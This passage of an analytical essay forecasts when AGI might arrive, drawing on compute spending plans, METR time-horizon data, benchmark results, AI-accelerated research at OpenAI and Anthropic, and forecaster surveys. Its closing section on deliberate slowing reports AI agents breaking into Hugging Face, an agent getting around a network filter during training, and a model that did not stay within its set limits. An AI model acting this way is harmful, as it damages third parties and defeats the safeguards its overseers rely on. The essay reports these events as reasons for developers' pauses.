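To forecast dates, Whitfill and colleagues compare OpenAI's past computing with the time horizons of its models, then apply the company's spending plans up to 2030, as reported in September 2025. In these plans, growth slows from about 2028. A model with a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. Delays are longer for later milestones because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown.

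A test of part of the theory used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which models of different sizes use the same algorithms. Ten times as much computing gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long, and the slope was similar for both families. The slope seemed to flatten for the largest models. If that effect is real, the delays would be longer, and a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability would arrive seven years late instead of two.

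The direction of these results is more reliable than the dates. Whitfill and colleagues call their scenario primarily illustrative, and it relies on one company's plans, which predate the large contracts of 2026. Their baseline also assumes that time horizons double every seven months, although growth has been faster since 2024. If models reach one-month time horizons before 2028, a later slowdown in computing growth will not delay that milestone.

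### Why the slowdown might not come

Revenue from AI could keep paying for growth in computing. Davidson estimates that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. A company that captured a tenth of that could pay for two sites like the worked example every year. Halstead notes that the computing trends in the AI Futures model date from December 2025, and that he now expects more investment than he did then.

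Spending is most likely to level off if customers are disappointed with AI, in which case AGI is probably further away for other reasons too. A forecaster who treats the slowdown in spending and the amount of compute AGI requires as independent will underestimate the chance of both very early and very late dates. Lead times for power, however, are harder to shorten by spending more.

Algorithms could also keep improving while computing slows. METR expects limits on computing to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but expects more investment in algorithms to offset part of the slowdown. In the simplified calculation, the million-fold requirement is met in June 2032 instead of December 2037 if efficiency keeps tripling. Whether it can keep tripling depends on what AI research needs most.

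### Whether research needs growing computing

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so experiments, rather than the number of researchers, may limit progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume this in their main model but acknowledge that the assumption is contestable. It rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more chips.

Davidson takes nearly the opposite view and expects AGI to increase the effort that goes into software research more than tenfold. When he wrote, software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. His best guess is that superintelligence would follow AGI within a year. METR is closer to Davidson's view, as it expects AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for one-month horizons.

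In an alternative version of their model, Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate for OpenAI that lies between these views. For producing new algorithms, it gives researchers' labour a weight of about 0.67 and computing a weight of 0.33. With these weights, ten times as much labour on the same chips gives 4.7 times as much research effort, whereas in the main model it adds nothing. The ratio λ ÷ β is about 0.95.

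This version hardly changes the effect of a slowdown as long as the researchers are human. OpenAI's staff grows only 1.6-fold a year, so halving the growth in computing would still reduce the growth of time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model.

AI researchers could multiply much faster, because better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. If the chips are fixed and the number of AI researchers rises in step with efficiency, a 10% gain in efficiency adds 10% more researchers, whose work raises efficiency by about another 6.4% (0.67 × 0.95 = 0.64). Each round of gains is therefore smaller than the last. Progress would accelerate only if better algorithms also made each AI researcher more capable, so that a 10% gain in efficiency raised their combined labour by more than about 16%. This is quite possible, but nobody has measured the effect.

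The weights are rough estimates for one company, from a period when people did nearly all the research. The formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing experiments. If some experiments are essential, the weight of computing will rise as AI labour becomes plentiful, and the process will fade sooner.

If the requirement is 10,000 times Grok 4, the dispute over whether algorithms keep improving or slow down with computing changes the date by only two months, because developers would reach the requirement at about the time growth in computing slows. The difference is five and a half years for a requirement of 1 million times Grok 4, and nearly 11 years for 100 million times.

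## Evidence for and against AGI in the early 2030s

Every date calculated so far depends on how much computation AGI needs, which nobody knows. Measurements of what AI systems can already do, and of how fast they are improving, provide a check that doesn't depend on that number. Most of these measurements cover software and AI research, where developers keep the best records and where faster progress would make later milestones arrive sooner.

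### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best known of these measurements. METR times people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, and each AI model attempts every task about eight times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results to find the model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, as Epoch AI explains in *METR Time Horizons*.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported that AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) introduced a task set with more long tasks in January 2026, on which the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of its 33 models on the new set, partly because some of the others were no longer available.

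Recent horizon estimates are very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a doubling every 4.7 months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The bottom of the interval implies a doubling every 5.6 months, and the top implies one every 3.5 months. Progress since 2023 has therefore been faster than the older seven-month trend even at the bottom of the interval, but the data can't show whether it accelerated again in early 2026.

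METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the measured trend effectively ends there.

The growth rate may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, which developers could expand quickly because it started as a small share of their computing. Once that share is large, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total computing, so the post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

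A system that fails half the time is of limited use on its own. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that there is no data for 95% or 99% reliability, and that software engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years.

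METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom do lasting damage. Witkin also argues that the people METR timed were too few and too similar. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, such as self-driving and using a computer, but with less robust data.

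AI companies have begun to publish how often AI succeeds at their own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these rates to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. The task lengths predicted from benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap exists because METR measures task length by timing generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster.

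OpenAI's figures also suggest that reliability is improving slowly. *Research acceleration*, an OpenAI update from 18 November 2026, estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks worth two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks worth four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through each month's two points puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, a doubling every 19 months.

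The curve is based on only two points, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. OpenAI also warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Still, the result agrees with Naam's finding that growth at 80% has been much slower than the benchmark trend.

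The next table shows when AI would reach tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, from four different starting points.

| Measurement | Starting horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | 16 hours, April 2026 | August 2028 | May 2030 |
| METR's tasks, 80% success | 4 hours, April 2026 | April 2029 | July 2031 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 50% success | 2.2 hours, October 2026 | January 2030 | July 2032 |
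| OpenAI's research tasks, 80% success | 16 minutes, October 2026 | January 2031 | April 2034 |

Six of the table's eight dates fall between 2029 and 2032, so the early 2030s look reasonable for year-long software projects. But a year is an arbitrary threshold, and a system that passed it might still be unable to do many other jobs. The table is also based on the assumption that high reliability improves as fast as the 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks kept doubling only every 19 months, the date in the last row would be late 2046.

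### Capability indices and exhausted benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score so that analysts can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the November update, states that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

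Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon on METR's tasks. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, and a gain of 16.4 points means it doubles every 3.7 months. The index is therefore evidence of fast growth on benchmarks, but it shows only a slight acceleration at OpenAI. It can't show whether performance on real work is improving at the same pace, because it consists of benchmarks too.

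Individual benchmarks have not stayed difficult for long. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts. The 62.7% score is the fair comparison with other models.

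On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems meant to challenge researchers, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch AI corrected the problems after finding errors in 42% of the whole benchmark, so the two scores are from different versions of the test. But the correction can't explain most of the rise, since Astra also solved the one remaining problem in the tier that no AI had solved.

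These results count against the view that AGI is distant because AI could not do such things. They are weaker evidence that AGI is close, because both tests have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models on such problems by reinforcement learning. The ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### How much AI research AI does

If AI speeds up its own development, AGI dates extrapolated from past trends will be too late. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged the results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving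 AI* notes that agents rarely did high-level planning.

In the November figures, the agents' success rates varied widely by task. They succeeded on 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but on only 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for running finished models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

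OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, they said people had come up with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea to people.

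In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team to keep the agents for three months. If output is proportional to the number of people, the agents make each remaining researcher about 1.7 times as productive. That is a large gain but far from automation. The estimate is rough at best, because the survey question was hypothetical.

**Anthropic's acceleration.** The strongest evidence comes from outside evaluators who spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two in its public risk report in August. In a private version, the company was less certain and allowed that the factor could be above two. METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

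By November METR had gone further. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A forecaster can therefore no longer cite Anthropic's August statement as evidence that AI has yet to double the pace. How firmly the new estimate replaces it is a harder question, as the range of results shows:

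| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's estimate when it released Haiku 5.5, before adding newer internal models | 1.7 times |

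Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the first explanation is right, the acceleration is partly an artefact. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

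METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with the leaders. These claims are compatible if the important inputs were staff, data or experiments rather than training runs, but outsiders can't check this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster.

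Staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive as they would be without it. METR treats this as very weak evidence because the estimates came from informal polls and describe how fast individuals work, which can differ from how fast the company moves. Even so, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain of about this size.

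She reasons that algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate of the increase in labour to about tenfold.

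The result is sensitive to the weights. If labour is weighted at 0.67 and computing at 0.33, the estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues used, the first step would need only a three- to fivefold gain in labour. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Kwa (2026), also of METR, used a different method and reached a lower minimum. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code is as good and as concise as before, he concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree, and an outsider would want to test the assumption about quality.

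Randomised trials could measure the effect directly, but they are getting harder to run. METR (2026) recruited 57 software developers, had them list their tasks, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Many developers no longer want to work without AI, so METR thinks its estimate of 1.04 to 1.2 is too low.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, though its view changed several times during the assessment. Its companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

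If a doubled pace lasted, a milestone five years away on the old trend would arrive in two and a half. This is a strong argument for early dates, but it rests on one year of data from one company. OpenAI's index, at 16.4 points a year, shows no comparable speed-up. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to tell by how much. He promised an analysis from Anthropic within weeks.

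### Open-ended research and firms' output

AI has done much worse when a research problem has no known solution. METR tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% cut takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*.

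Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, improvements that people could have made for $2,500 to $3,750. METR defines the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which AI and people give equal value. It put this horizon between $0 and $3,300 for the six models, and people were the better investment above it.

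One heavily optimised contest is a narrow test, and METR ran it before the newest models were available. The two later models also did better than the two earlier ones. But the result supports the OpenAI researchers who think that agents lack "research taste". If AI remains weak at this, it could speed up every experiment, but progress would still depend on how well people choose which experiments to run.

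AI has also affected companies' output less than their activity. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. This casts some doubt on estimates like Kwa's that start from the amount of code. McKinsey's 2026 survey found that the share of large firms expanding their use of AI agents had risen from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

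Companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, so weak results from AI in ordinary firms are poor evidence against AGI by the early 2030s. They are stronger evidence that a system with a high benchmark score can't necessarily replace a worker. A forecaster who assumes it can will announce AGI too early, even if the scores are accurate.

### What forecasters predict

Published forecasts range from the late 2020s to the next century, partly because they are about different milestones. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two well-known questions on general AI. To count as "weakly general", a single system must pass several older tests, including mathematics from an American university entrance exam and a 1984 video game. To count as the "first general AI system", it must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to detect the machine, answer questions in many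 academic subjects, solve programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median participant gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100.

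In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people and, separately, when the same would be true of every occupation.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 |
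| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than 90% of professionals, if it happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |

The experts' median date of 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's question assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. With an 80% chance of that, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. Quoting 2050 without the condition makes the experts sound more confident than they are.

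Definitions and wording explain much of the spread in these dates. The two AI Impacts questions should have similar answers, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, yet their dates are 69 years apart. On Metaculus, the date for the stronger definition is four years later than the date for the weaker one. The October 2032 date is for a system that must control a robot, which AGI as defined here need not do, but that could pass every test without being able to do most professional work.

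Different standards explain only part of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project compares AI with top human experts, a standard at least as strict as the Forecasting Research Institute's, which uses the best tenth of professionals, yet it expects AI to get there far sooner. The two groups mainly disagree about how much AI research can accelerate and how well success on benchmarks carries over to jobs. The spring 2026 survey came before GPT-6 Astra and METR's findings at Anthropic, so it doesn't show how the same experts would answer now.

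Superforecasters and AI experts have repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute now thinks its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

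Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the median date by which researchers expected machines to be able to do every task also moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Metaculus's date for general AI moved earlier by well over a decade in the early 2020s and has since stayed mostly in the early 2030s. Such large revisions mean that the medians reflect opinion at the time more than a stable estimate.

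Insiders also underestimated the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected much acceleration.

Errors in the other direction come mostly from predictions about real work. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would by now complete software tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that this overstates the length of task AI can reliably do inside the companies by a factor of more than 100. If that length doubles every five months, a factor of 100 takes almost three years to make up. A forecaster who has been surprised by benchmarks should therefore change their date for passing the next benchmark by more than their date for AGI.

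### Deliberate slowing

Developers can also choose to slow down, and in 2026 some did. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September an agent got around a network filter during training, and OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Reuters reported that the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

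These interruptions had little visible effect on the overall pace. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, eleven weeks after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, a period that included the pauses, and still found the company improving its models at about twice the old rate.

On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A company gives up little by supporting a slower pace until someone specifies how much slower and checks that its rivals comply.

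The delay depends on the kind of slowdown. A three-month pause delays AGI by at most three months, and probably less, because new chips keep arriving and researchers can prepare the next run during the pause. Permanently halving the pace from December 2026 would move a milestone due in January 2031 to early 2035. At Anthropic, however, halving the current pace would only return it to roughly the pace of 2024 and 2025, so a forecast based on the trend from those years already assumes a slowdown of this size.

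A slowdown by one company changes the date of the first AGI only if that company would have been first and no rival takes its place. An agreement among all the leading developers, or a law, could delay the date by years. Forecasters can first estimate the date assuming no deliberate slowdown, then separately estimate the chance and likely length of a coordinated one. If a coordinated slowdown limited training but not data centre construction, the largest sites would keep growing, and developers would have far more compute when it ended.
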